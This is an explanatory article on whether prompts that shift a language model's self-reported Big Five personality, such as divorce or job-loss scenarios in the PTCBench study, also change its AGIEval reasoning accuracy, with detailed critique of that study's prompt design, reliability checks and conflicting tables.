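# Do prompts that change a language model's self-described personality also change its reasoning accuracy?

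## What are a model's self-described personality and its reasoning score?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer personality questionnaires and reasoning tests. Researchers use the questionnaire answers to describe the personality a model presents, and the test answers to measure how well it reasons. Both sets of answers depend on the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds, so a prompt that changes one may also change the other. Does a prompt that shifts a model's self-described personality also shift its accuracy on reasoning tests, and if so, does the personality shift cause the change in accuracy?

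In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality questionnaire with and without a described situation. They first told the model to be itself and answer each item with a number from 1 to 5. They then added that the model had been at a certain place for a while and was going through an event, such as unemployment, and told it to immerse itself in that situation. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, they also compared scores on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, with and without such contexts.

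The comparison uses a model's trait score and exam accuracy under both the plain prompt and the job-loss prompt. The accuracy shift is the accuracy under the job-loss prompt minus the accuracy under the plain prompt, in percentage points. A model that goes from 60% correct to 57% has an accuracy shift of −3. Trait scores and accuracy are coupled if they tend to change together, whether or not one causes the other.

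### From questionnaire answers to a trait score

Psychologists mostly describe personality with the Big Five, five broad traits. Openness covers intellectual curiosity, imagination and a taste for art and unconventional ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, self-discipline and dependability. Extraversion covers talkativeness, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers good nature, cooperation and trust. Neuroticism is the tendency to get upset easily, the opposite of emotional stability.

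Studies of language models often use one of two personality questionnaires. Yu and colleagues used the NEO Five-Factor Inventory (NEO-FFI). According to UBC Sauder's *NEO Five Factor Inventory (NEO-FFI)*, it has 60 items, twelve for each trait, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The IPIP-NEO is a public-domain counterpart to a longer NEO questionnaire. It has 300 items, 60 for each trait, and there is also a 120-item short form. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.85 between the IPIP-NEO and NEO scales in people, so the two families of questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

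The trait score is an average. For trait $j$ with $n_j$ items, where $x_{ij}$ is the scored answer to item $i$,

$$\bar{X}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} x_{ij}.$$

Some researchers report the sum of the item scores instead of the mean. With twelve items, each scored from 1 to 5, the sum runs from 12 to 60, and a sum of 45 corresponds to a mean of 3.75. If a study using sums reports that a trait "fell by 10", the mean fell by about 0.8.

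Some answers must be reversed before they are averaged. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), the free collection behind the IPIP-NEO, includes both "Express myself easily" and "Keep in the background" among its Extraversion items. Agreement with the first indicates high Extraversion, while agreement with the second indicates low Extraversion. The IPIP scoring rule therefore subtracts answers to the second kind of item from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4.

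Suppose a model under the plain prompt answers 4 to "Express myself easily" and 2 to "Keep in the background". The second item is reversed, so its answer counts as 6 − 2 = 4, and the mean is 4. After the job-loss prompt, the model answers 2 and 4. The reversed item now counts as 2, and the mean drops to 2. A researcher who forgot the reversal would get a mean of 3 both times and miss the change. Reversed items also prevent a model from scoring high by agreeing with everything, since answering 4 to both items gives the neutral mean of 3.

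In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues presented each questionnaire item separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They took the model's answer to be the response option it rated as the most probable continuation of the prompt. They repeated this 1,250 times per model, varying the short biographies and instructions around the items. Across 18 models, all now several generations old, the answers were more consistent and more valid in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, was published in 2025. Yu and colleagues instead had the model write a single number, shuffled the order of the response options, and kept earlier answers in the conversation.

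*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites evidence that personality scores in language models vary with paraphrase, item order and conversation history. A change in score after the model is given news of a job loss is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the change an ordinary rewording would produce. The score is also self-reported, and whether it predicts the model's behavior elsewhere is a separate empirical question.

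### Four ways to change the personality a model shows

The job-loss prompt is a situational cue, which places the model in a location or a life event, whereas a trait prompt names the trait. Yu and colleagues used a line that begins "You are a person with the following traits", with low, medium and high settings for each of five traits. Serapio-García and colleagues built their trait prompts from 104 adjectives, with nine levels for each trait.

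Further training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, using example text that displays the desired trait. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* cites Li and colleagues (2025), who report that training on dialogue grounded in human data instils traits better than prompting alone. Activation steering changes the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes as it processes and generates text, to push behaviour in a chosen direction. It leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. Deng and colleagues (2024), whom Yu and colleagues cite, induced traits at the level of neurons.

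The choice of method matters because a prompt can change more than the trait. For example, a prompt about losing a job also introduces money worries, a role to play and a few dozen extra words, any of which might affect an answer about algebra. Steering adds no words, but it may also affect more than the trait.

### AGIEval, the exam

AGIEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2024, *AGIEval*) assembled its 20 tasks in English and Chinese at Microsoft from exams written for people. In the first version of the paper, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) explain that they left out every question that would need a human marker, and they list the sources of the rest. The law school questions come from exams given between 1991 and 2016 for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. LogiQA comes from the Chinese civil service exam, and its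 English version is a translation. AQuA-RAT supplies algebra word problems like those in the GRE and GMAT, two graduate admission tests. The other two English tasks below come from the SAT, the American college admission test.

Seven English tasks, all multiple choice, are relevant to the personality question. The question counts and answer options below come from a data table in Jiang's *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025). The prompt lengths come from *AGIEval*, in the documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks.

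| Task | Content | Questions | Options | Chance | Mean prompt length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | Algebra word problems | 254 | 5 | 20% | 290 |
| LogiQA | Civil service logic questions | 651 | 4 | 25% | 912 |
| LSAT-AR | Analytical reasoning | 230 | 5 | 20% | 946 |
| LSAT-LR | Logical reasoning | 510 | 5 | 20% | 1,157 |
| LSAT-RC | Reading comprehension | 269 | 5 | 20% | 3,653 |
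| SAT-English | English | 206 | 4 | 25% | 4,618 |
| SAT-Math | Mathematics | 220 | 4 | 25% | 392 |

Zhong and colleagues print 260 for LSAT-RC. The released data has 269, by both Jiang's count and EvalScope's.

In one AQuA-RAT question from EvalScope's documentation, a car drives at constant speed towards a tower, and in ten minutes the angle from the car to the top of the tower grows from 45° to 60°. The model has to work out how much longer the car will take to reach the tower. If the tower has height $h$, the car starts at distance $h$ and is at $h/\sqrt{3}$ ten minutes later, so the rest of the trip takes $10/(\sqrt{3}-1) = 5(\sqrt{3}+1)$ minutes, a little under 14. The model picks one of five options and gets a point only if it picks the right one.

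The seven tasks have 2,340 questions in total, and blind guessing would get about 22% of them right. LogiQA makes up 28% of the questions, so overall accuracy depends on whether a researcher pools all the questions or averages the seven task scores, which gives LogiQA a weight of only one seventh. On the small tasks, a few answers can noticeably change the score. One question in SAT-English is worth about half a percentage point, so a 2-point shift in accuracy there means a net change of four answers.

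Several AGIEval tasks depend on a passage that comes before the question. The official repository lists a separate passage field for LogiQA, the three LSAT tasks and the SAT, but not for AQuA-RAT. Judging by the prompt lengths, the passage matters most in LSAT-RC and SAT-English. EvalScope also offers SAT-English without its passage, which cuts the average prompt from 4,618 characters to 436. The two versions are different tests with nearly the same name, so unless a study specifies which one it used, readers can't tell whether the prompt included the passage.

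Older results on AGIEval show that accuracy can change a lot for reasons unrelated to personality. In tests published by Zhong and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 scored 40.6% on AQuA-RAT when it had to answer immediately and 73.2% when the prompt first told it to think step by step. The same instruction raised its SAT-Math score from 64.6% to 95.0% but made almost no difference on LSAT-RC. EvalScope's current settings turn on step-by-step reasoning by default, so a gap that large between two runs today would more likely come from a difference in setup. Still, if the job-loss text made a model reason less before answering, its accuracy on the mathematics tasks could fall a long way. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, however much the prompt changes its Openness.

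### Personality and intelligence in people

The expectation that personality and reasoning might vary together comes from research on humans, and Yu and colleagues describe their model results as consistent with it. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) pooled 272 studies with 162,636 participants. Roughly 200 of the studies provided correlations between each Big Five trait and general intelligence. Openness had a correlation of 0.17 and Neuroticism one of −0.08, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Extraversion (−0.01), Agreeableness (0.00) and Conscientiousness (−0.02) had almost no correlation with intelligence. Correcting for measurement error strengthens the correlations for Openness and Neuroticism only slightly, to 0.20 and −0.09.

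These correlations are weak. Squaring 0.17 gives about 0.03, so differences in Openness account for about 3% of the differences in intelligence scores. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, a person one standard deviation above average in Openness would score about 2.5 points above average. Much of this relation comes from interest in ideas, which correlates with intelligence at 0.25, compared with 0.06 for interest in aesthetics. The figure for Conscientiousness gives little reason to expect a "careless" model to reason badly. Conscientious people perform better at school and at work, but Anglim and colleagues attribute this to effort, not ability.

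The direction of causation is also unclear. Curious people may learn more because they put more effort into intellectual pursuits, or able people may come to enjoy those pursuits because they are good at them. Neuroticism may cause test anxiety that lowers scores, or low ability may cause the anxiety. Anglim and colleagues found that the correlation with Neuroticism was no stronger when the test had high stakes, which is some evidence against the idea that anxiety lowers scores. They also acknowledge that their data measure people at one point in time, which limits conclusions about causes.

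A correlation between a trait and test scores across people doesn't show how one person's score would change if that person's trait changed. Taller adults tend to weigh more, for example, but gaining weight doesn't make an adult taller. Applying such a correlation to a model is even less justified. If Openness goes with intelligence because curious people spend years reading, a sentence in a prompt can't reproduce that effect, because it doesn't change the model's weights or what the model learned in training. Anxiety can affect performance within a single exam, so it is the more plausible human parallel for a job-loss prompt, but the high-stakes comparison weakens that explanation.

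### Three ways a cue could act

Suppose a model reads that it has lost its job, and its answers to a personality questionnaire change. There are three basic possibilities for its score on the reasoning exam.

- The cue changes accuracy through the trait. The model becomes less conscientious in some sense that extends beyond the questionnaire, checks its algebra less, and makes more mistakes.
- The cue changes both, separately. The questionnaire answers shift because an unemployed person might well answer that way. The exam answers shift because the added text distracts the model, or because it writes shorter reasoning.
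- The cue changes only the self-report. Accuracy stays within the variation that repeated runs would show anyway.

A little notation makes the difference precise. Let $a$ be the change in the trait score that the cue produces, $b$ the change in accuracy that each point of the trait causes, and $c$ whatever the cue does to accuracy by other routes. The accuracy shift is then

$$\Delta = ab + c.$$

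In the first case $c$ is zero, in the second $b$ is zero, and in the third both are zero. Mixtures are also possible. For example, $ab$ and $c$ can cancel out, which makes accuracy seem unaffected.

A questionnaire and an exam measure $a$ and $\Delta$ but leave $b$ and $c$ unknown. If Conscientiousness drops by 10 points and accuracy by 3 percentage points, accuracy may fall by 0.3 percentage points for each point of Conscientiousness lost, with no other effect ($b = 0.3$, $c = 0$), or the trait may have no effect and the extra text may lower accuracy by 3 points ($b = 0$, $c = -3$). The measurements fit both explanations equally well. Adding more cues doesn't necessarily help, because the cues that change the self-report most may also be the most distracting. A divorce, for example, probably changes the self-report more and distracts the model more than an evening in a restaurant. The self-report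 and accuracy would then look strongly coupled across a dozen situations even if $b$ were zero in all of them. Telling the explanations apart requires changing the trait while holding the prompt's other effects fixed, and Yu and colleagues leave such controlled trait interventions to future work.

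## Do situational cues change the personality a model reports?

Yu and colleagues built PTCBench to test whether situational cues change the personality a model reports. The benchmark covers six places (a bar, a restaurant, a campus, home, work and a vehicle) and six life events (the birth of a child, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and unemployment). They took both lists from psychological research on people so that they could compare the models' changes with published findings on humans. They tested four models released in 2024 or 2025: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b. They also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, two agent systems that give a model further instructions and let it work through a task in steps, running both on GPT-4o-mini. The tests produced 39,240 trait records.

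An earlier version of PTCBench, called LLMPTBench, appeared as a conference poster in 2025. *Exploring Personality Trait Change of LLM-Based AI Systems*, by Ma and Wang, used the same questionnaire, places and events with three models and the same two agent systems. Ma and Wang also co-wrote PTCBench.

### The largest shifts follow divorce and job loss

With GPT-4o-mini, the divorce prompt lowered the Extraversion sum by 10.3 points and the Agreeableness sum by 5.6. It raised the Neuroticism sum by 11.6, which means that the average Neuroticism answer moved almost a full step. Trait prompts that set Extraversion high or low gave the same model Extraversion sums of 52.5 and 20.9, a gap of about 32 points. The divorce prompt lowered Extraversion by about a third of that gap without naming the trait.

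Yu and colleagues report even larger changes in Claude Sonnet 4 after negative events. Its Conscientiousness and Agreeableness fell by more than 12 points, and its Neuroticism rose by more than 14. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the largest gains from happy events. When the prompt described a new relationship or a marriage, its Extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points and its Agreeableness by about 5.

AutoGen's Conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points at several of the places, while GPT-4o-mini's on its own typically fell by about 2. Since AutoGen ran on GPT-4o-mini, most of that difference must come from the instructions and conversation structure that AutoGen adds.

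The evidence that life events change GPT-4o-mini's self-reported personality comes from the two unhappy events, Divorce and Unemployment. Yu and colleagues report each event's effect as a standardized mean change (the change in the score divided by its standard deviation) with a 95% confidence interval. Under Divorce, Neuroticism rose by 2.27 standard deviations (interval 0.68 to 3.87) and Extraversion fell by 1.68 (0.40 to 2.96). Conscientiousness and Agreeableness also fell clearly. Under Unemployment, the intervals exclude zero for Conscientiousness, Extraversion and Neuroticism. All twenty intervals for the other four events include zero.

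Yu and colleagues also conclude that the models' responses to life events often exceed human ones by an order of magnitude. The average effect of divorce across the five traits is 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.05 for people. But the two figures are divided by different kinds of standard deviation. The human one reflects how much people differ from each other, while the model's reflects how much repeated tests of one system differ, which can be far less. If repeated tests have a standard deviation of half a point, a 10-point fall in a score is a fall of 20 standard deviations. Gemini's Extraversion under Divorce has an effect size of −18.5, with an interval from −33.4 to −3.7. This is probably due more to a small standard deviation than to an extreme reaction.

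### The situated prompt adds more than a situation

The baseline prompt and the situated prompt differ in several ways besides the place and the event, so the prompt design does not isolate the effect of the context, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say.

| Part of the prompt | Baseline | Situated |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Be yourself and consider the context of a personality test" | "Be yourself, but consider the context of your current situation" |
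| Place and event | None | A place where the model has been for a while, and an event it is going through |
| Immersion | None | An instruction to immerse itself fully |
| Hint | None | Place and event "might subtly influence your thoughts and reactions" |
| Earlier scores | None | The model's trait scores from the baseline test |
| Earlier answers | None | A few questions and answers from the baseline test |
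| Task | Take a personality test | "Retake" the test "under this new situation" |
| Answer format | One number from 1 to 5, no explanation | The same |

Language models learn to follow instructions, so a model may change its answers to a personality test because the prompt hints that they should change. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Suppose a researcher shows a volunteer her old test scores, asks her to picture herself going through a divorce, mentions that this might influence her reactions, and has her take the test again. The volunteer would probably guess that the researcher expects different answers, and she might supply them. If a model changes its self-report for the same reason, it is complying with the prompt, and there is little reason to expect the change to affect its accuracy in algebra.

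Some of PTCBench's results suggest that the shared parts of the template matter. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with preset traits, Conscientiousness fell by 1.6 to 1.8 points across all six places if the preset was high, and rose by 0.9 to 1.0 across the same places if it was low. A shift this uniform can't depend much on which place the prompt names. Neuroticism with a high preset fell by 2 to 3 points in all twelve contexts, including divorce. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a preset personality regulates how the model responds to events. One simpler possibility is that the parts all situated prompts share pull extreme scores towards the middle. Another is that a score near the top of the scale, like the high preset's average of 55 out of 60 for Neuroticism, has more room to fall than to rise.

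The earlier scores and answers could also work against the hint by keeping the new answers close to the old ones. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of leaving a model's previous answers in the prompt during a personality test. Each of seven models took the test three times, with the answer options in different orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 45% of the questions without the history and 91% with it. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with false ones, always the neutral option, which the models had chosen only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo now chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. These are old models, but the result shows how strongly sample answers can steer later ones. In PTCBench, then, the hint may enlarge the shift while the sample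 answers shrink it, and the published scores don't show which effect is larger.

Even a conversation with no emotional content can move a score. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms. Their scores hardly differed between conversations, but over a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges, the scores drifted up in four of the five models and slightly down in the fifth, GPT-OSS. A fair baseline for the divorce prompt would therefore be a second test with the same earlier scores and sample answers, but with uneventful text in place of the divorce.

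More direct evidence for the compliance reading comes from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), which compares questionnaire answers with generation probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to produce particular text. Prompts that gave the model a demographic identity shifted its questionnaire answers in the direction expected for that group, but shifted its generation probabilities in no coherent direction. When the researchers reworded questionnaire items to make it less obvious what they measured, the models answered them less consistently. Both findings are consistent with a model that recognizes what a questionnaire measures and answers accordingly. The study tested demographic identities, not life events, so it makes compliance in PTCBench more plausible but does not establish it.

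### How much do scores move without a cue?

In the 2026 conference paper *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured how much personality scores change when only the order or wording of the questions changes. They gave questionnaires to 25 open-source models, with the questions in 250 different orders and in 100 different wordings, and collected more than two million answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale when only the question order changed.

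PTCBench sums twelve answers for each trait. If those answers vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per answer gives the sum a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{12} \approx 1.0$. If all twelve move together, it is $0.3 \times 12 = 3.6$. GPT-4o-mini's Neuroticism score rises by 11.6 after the divorce prompt, more than three times the larger value, so reordering the questions is unlikely to explain the change. Reordering alone could explain its typical 2-point drop in Conscientiousness across the location prompts. Smaller models vary more than this, so these rough estimates are too low for them.

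Tosato and colleagues also found that keeping the conversation history made answers vary less in the four models above 50 billion parameters but more in the 19 smaller ones. Letting models reason before answering generally increased the variation. In GPT-OSS, including the 120b version that Yu and colleagues used, the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Paraphrasing the questions produced more variation than reordering them, but only in the large models.

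Questionnaire scores can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with what the questions ask. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and compared them with 20,993 people. They separated two influences on the answers: the trait, and a response bias, which is a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item asks. Let $\bar{R}_f$ be a respondent's mean raw answer to normal items, $\bar{R}_r$ the mean raw answer to reversed items, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Their estimates are

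$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m.$$

A person high in Neuroticism agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", which makes the trait estimate $\hat\theta$ large. A respondent who agrees with both has a large response bias estimate $\hat b$ instead. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Proprietary models showed less response bias than open-weight ones, but still more than the average person.

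The same bias could produce a false personality change. Suppose a prompt makes a model lower every raw answer by one step. On a trait with eight normal and four reversed items, the normal items lower the sum by 8 and the reversed items raise it by 4, so the trait appears to fall by 4 points. If a fraction $p$ of the items is reversed, a uniform shift of $\delta$ in the raw answers changes the mean trait score by $(1-2p)\delta$. This change is zero only when half of the items are reversed. Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state, so they didn't measure whether a prompt changes the bias. Yu and colleagues could check this by scoring the normal and reversed items separately.

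Bias alone probably doesn't explain the pattern under Divorce. If most items on both scales are normal items, a general tendency to agree less would lower both Extraversion and Neuroticism. But GPT-4o-mini's Extraversion fell while its Neuroticism rose, much as one would expect if the model were answering for someone in distress.

### Reliability, and the trials that were run again

Yu and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to measure how well repeated tests agree. This is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the things measured rather than disagreement between runs, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. They report it for a single run and for the average of several runs.

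| System | Baseline, single run | Baseline, average | Situated, single run | Situated, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Agreement fell in every system once the prompt described a situation. Averaging hides much of the disagreement, because random differences between runs partly cancel. The relation between a single run's reliability $r_1$ and that of an average of $k$ runs is

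$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

GPT-4o-mini's baseline of 0.67 gives 0.91 with five runs and 0.86 with three. All five baseline averages match $k=5$, the number of trials given in the main text, although the appendix describes three runs per assessment. No single $k$ reproduces the situated averages, because GPT-4o-mini's fits three runs and CAMEL's fits five.

The more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues accepted a score only if the intraclass correlation of the averaged runs was above 0.8, and automatically repeated trials that varied more. Suppose a model's Extraversion sum is 35 half the time and 45 the other half. Three runs will all agree a quarter of the time. A researcher who keeps only the sets that agree will see no variation in a model whose score swings by 10 points. The actual rule is less strict, but it also hides variation. It guarantees that the averaged values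 in the table look reliable, and it can inflate the standardized changes by shrinking the standard deviation.

High agreement between scores wouldn't show that the questionnaire measures a trait. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is stable, so a biased model can give the same misleading score every time. The simulated patients in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* also gave tightly clustered scores, but these were systematically higher than the published scores for the cases they played.

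### Conflicts in the published trait data

PTCBench's main text and appendix list different models. The appendix describes tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 2.0, the same three models as on the LLMPTBench poster, but two of these are not among the four in the main text. In the poster, Ma and Wang describe AutoGen's traits as rigidly stable and largely unaffected by context, whereas in the later PTCBench paper AutoGen is the least stable system.

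The text and the tables conflict on how places affect reported personality. In the text, Gemini's Openness and Extraversion rise at every place, by up to 10 points. In the detailed table, both traits fall slightly at all six places, and the standard errors are larger than the changes. The same table has identical standard errors for Gemini and GPT-OSS-120b, and GPT-OSS-120b's changes in Extraversion are 1.6 times Gemini's at several places. In a smaller discrepancy, Divorce raises the Extraversion of GPT-4o-mini with a low Extraversion preset by 0.67 in the text but lowers it by 0.67 in the table.

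For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, the effect sizes for life events are nearly constant multiples of the human effect sizes, trait by trait. Here are the values for Neuroticism, with each model's ratio to the human figure.

| Event | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ratio | GPT-OSS-120b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth of a child | −0.038 | −0.057 | 1.50 | −0.068 | 1.79 |
| Divorce | −0.065 | −0.098 | 1.51 | −0.117 | 1.80 |
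| New relationship | −0.116 | −0.174 | 1.50 | −0.209 | 1.80 |
| Marriage | −0.023 | −0.035 | 1.52 | −0.041 | 1.78 |
| Graduation | −0.164 | −0.246 | 1.50 | −0.295 | 1.80 |
| Unemployment | −0.095 | −0.143 | 1.51 | −0.171 | 1.80 |

The other traits follow the same pattern with different ratios, such as about 1.3 for Claude and about 1.5 for GPT-OSS-120b on Openness. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini show no similar pattern. In the human column, the effect of a new relationship on Agreeableness is listed as −0.084, which is impossible because it falls outside its own interval of −0.020 to 0.188. The same entry in the Claude and GPT-OSS-120b columns also falls outside its interval. Yu and colleagues do not explain these patterns.

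The conflict matters most for GPT-OSS-120b, because it is the only model also tested on the AGIEval exam, and it has no row in the reliability table. By the effect sizes above, its Neuroticism fell slightly under Divorce and Unemployment. But the AGIEval table, which pairs each exam result with a trait change, lists increases of 56 to 58% for the same two events. The figures for Conscientiousness under Divorce also conflict, with a small rise in the effect sizes and a 30% drop in the AGIEval table. The AGIEval table covers only the combinations of place and event with the largest changes, which would explain larger figures but not opposite signs. The appendix text supports the AGIEval table, since it gives the largest rise in Neuroticism as 17.9 points, which would be 58% of a baseline of about 31, close to the other models' baselines.

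According to the AGIEval table, the prompts used to test GPT-OSS-120b greatly changed its self-reported personality, but according to the effect sizes, they barely changed it. If the effect sizes are correct, there was almost no personality shift that could have affected the model's accuracy.

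## What did the AGIEval experiment find?

GPT-OSS-120b's average accuracy on AGIEval rose by between 0.65 and 4.39 percentage points under every situational cue that Yu and colleagues tested. The cues included divorce and job loss, which also sharply raised the model's self-reported Neuroticism. However, the published decimals suggest that the runs with a cue used only about 50 questions per task, while the baseline run used all of them. With so few questions, gains of this size are within sampling error. The baseline scores are also so low on five of the seven tasks that the prompts may have lacked the passages the questions refer to.

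For each trait, Yu and colleagues tested the three combinations of place and event that moved GPT-OSS-120b's self-report furthest from its baseline, which gives 15 rows of results. For Openness and Neuroticism they picked increases, and for the other three traits they picked decreases. They then ran the seven English tasks under each combination and compared the scores with a default run that had no context. Their summary figure is the plain average of the seven accuracy shifts,

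$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{t=1}^{7}\left(p_t^{\text{cue}} - p_t^{\text{default}}\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the accuracy on task $t$. The default average is 56.0%.

The 15 rows contain only ten different combinations, because some appear under more than one trait. The table lists each combination once, with accuracies in percent. O, C, E, A and N are the initials of the five traits. The number after each letter is the percentage change in that self-reported trait for which Yu and colleagues chose the combination.

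| Place and event | Chosen for | AQuA-RAT | LogiQA | LSAT-AR | LSAT-LR | LSAT-RC | SAT-English | SAT-Math | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | | 89.0 | 37.5 | 17.8 | 40.6 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 95.9 | |
| Vehicle, new relationship | O +20 | 95.9 | 30.0 | 26.1 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 98.0 | +2.05 |
| Work, new relationship | O +18 | 95.9 | 40.0 | 21.7 | 34.0 | 46.9 | 60.0 | 98.0 | +0.65 |
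| Bar, new relationship | O +17 | 96.0 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 98.0 | +3.78 |
| Home, unemployment | C −31, E −35, N +56 | 95.9 | 38.0 | 17.4 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 98.0 | +1.94 |
| Vehicle, unemployment | C −28, E −37 | 95.9 | 44.0 | 12.0 | 38.0 | 59.2 | 66.0 | 98.0 | +3.01 |
| Campus, unemployment | E −35 | 95.9 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 61.2 | 98.0 | +1.98 |
| Vehicle, divorce | C −30, A −32, N +58 | 95.9 | 30.0 | 15.6 | 42.0 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 98.0 | +1.06 |
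| Home, divorce | A −29 | 95.9 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 70.8 | 98.0 | +4.39 |
| Work, divorce | A −28 | 95.9 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 98.0 | +3.17 |
| Bar, divorce | N +56 | 93.9 | 40.8 | 25.0 | 42.0 | 43.8 | 66.0 | 98.0 | +2.48 |

Yu and colleagues print their questionnaire prompts but not the exam prompt, so readers can't tell whether the exam prompt also contained the model's earlier trait scores or the hint that the situation might influence its thoughts. They also don't report the reasoning setting for these runs or the number of repetitions.

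### The claims and the scores disagree

In the best of Yu and colleagues' three Openness rows, average AGIEval accuracy rises by 3.78 points, or 7% of the default average. Yet they write that contexts which raise Openness by about 20% bring "up to +20% improvements in overall AGIEval accuracy". In the row where Openness rises by 20%, average accuracy rises by 2.05 points. LogiQA accuracy in that row falls from 37.5% to 30.0%, although they name LogiQA as one of the tasks that benefit.

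Yu and colleagues call increases in Neuroticism the most consistently harmful change and describe accuracy drops across nearly all tasks. But the average shift is positive in all three Neuroticism rows (1.06, 2.48 and 1.94 points). Of the 21 task scores in those rows, 15 are above the default and six are below it. The three Openness rows, which they present as evidence of broad gains, have the same split.

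The appendix links larger drops in Agreeableness to consistent declines in LSAT-RC and SAT-English scores, but five of the six relevant scores rose. One of them, 70.8% under Home with Divorce, is the highest SAT-English score in the table.

The claim about Conscientiousness fits the results somewhat better. Yu and colleagues write that a drop in this trait mainly hurts structured analytical tasks, and they name LSAT-AR and LSAT-LR. LSAT-AR accuracy is below the default in all three Conscientiousness rows, but two of the declines are small (0.4 and 2.3 points). The largest is from 17.8% to 12.0%, and both scores are below the 20% expected from blind guessing. LSAT-LR accuracy falls by 0.6 and 2.6 points in two rows and rises by 1.4 points in the third.

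Yu and colleagues also contradict themselves. In Finding 5, their summary of the experiment, they write that stress-related contexts such as divorce and unemployment "tend to improve reasoning ability", but in the discussion they write that lower Conscientiousness or higher Neuroticism degrades reasoning. The rows with lower Conscientiousness and higher Neuroticism are all divorce or unemployment rows, so both claims are about the same runs. The table supports Finding 5, at least in the direction of the shifts.

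Happy and unhappy events had similar effects on accuracy, though their effects would probably differ if the trait changes were driving it. The average shift is 2.2 points for the three new-relationship combinations, 2.3 for the three unemployment combinations and 2.8 for the four divorce combinations. Larger trait changes don't go with larger accuracy shifts either. Among the Openness rows, the smallest trait change (17%) comes with the largest gain, and among the Neuroticism rows, the largest trait change (58%) comes with the smallest gain. This isn't strong evidence, because Yu and colleagues tested only the extremes, so the trait changes within each group are too similar. They published no exam scores for a context that left the self-report roughly unchanged, which would be the most useful comparison.

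### One set of scores, three traits

The original table lists Vehicle with Divorce under Conscientiousness, Agreeableness and Neuroticism, with the same seven accuracies each time. These entries come from a single run, or a single set of runs, in which at least three traits changed together, so the average shift of 1.06 points doesn't isolate the effect of any one trait.

Home with Unemployment also appears three times, under Conscientiousness, Extraversion and Neuroticism, and Vehicle with Unemployment appears twice. These three combinations fill eight of the 15 rows. The combinations in all three Conscientiousness rows also appear under another trait, so no exam result applies to Conscientiousness alone.

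Because of the repetition, one result can support several explanations. When discussing Conscientiousness, Yu and colleagues attribute the low LSAT-AR accuracy of Vehicle with Divorce to lost persistence and rule-following. When discussing Agreeableness, they use the same combination as an example of weaker reading comprehension, but its LSAT-RC score of 60.0% is the highest in the table.

To estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, a statistical model would need many more than ten contexts, and the traits would have to vary separately across them. It would also need all five trait changes for each combination, but Yu and colleagues publish only the changes that qualified the combination for the table. For example, the table doesn't give the change in Extraversion under Vehicle with Divorce.

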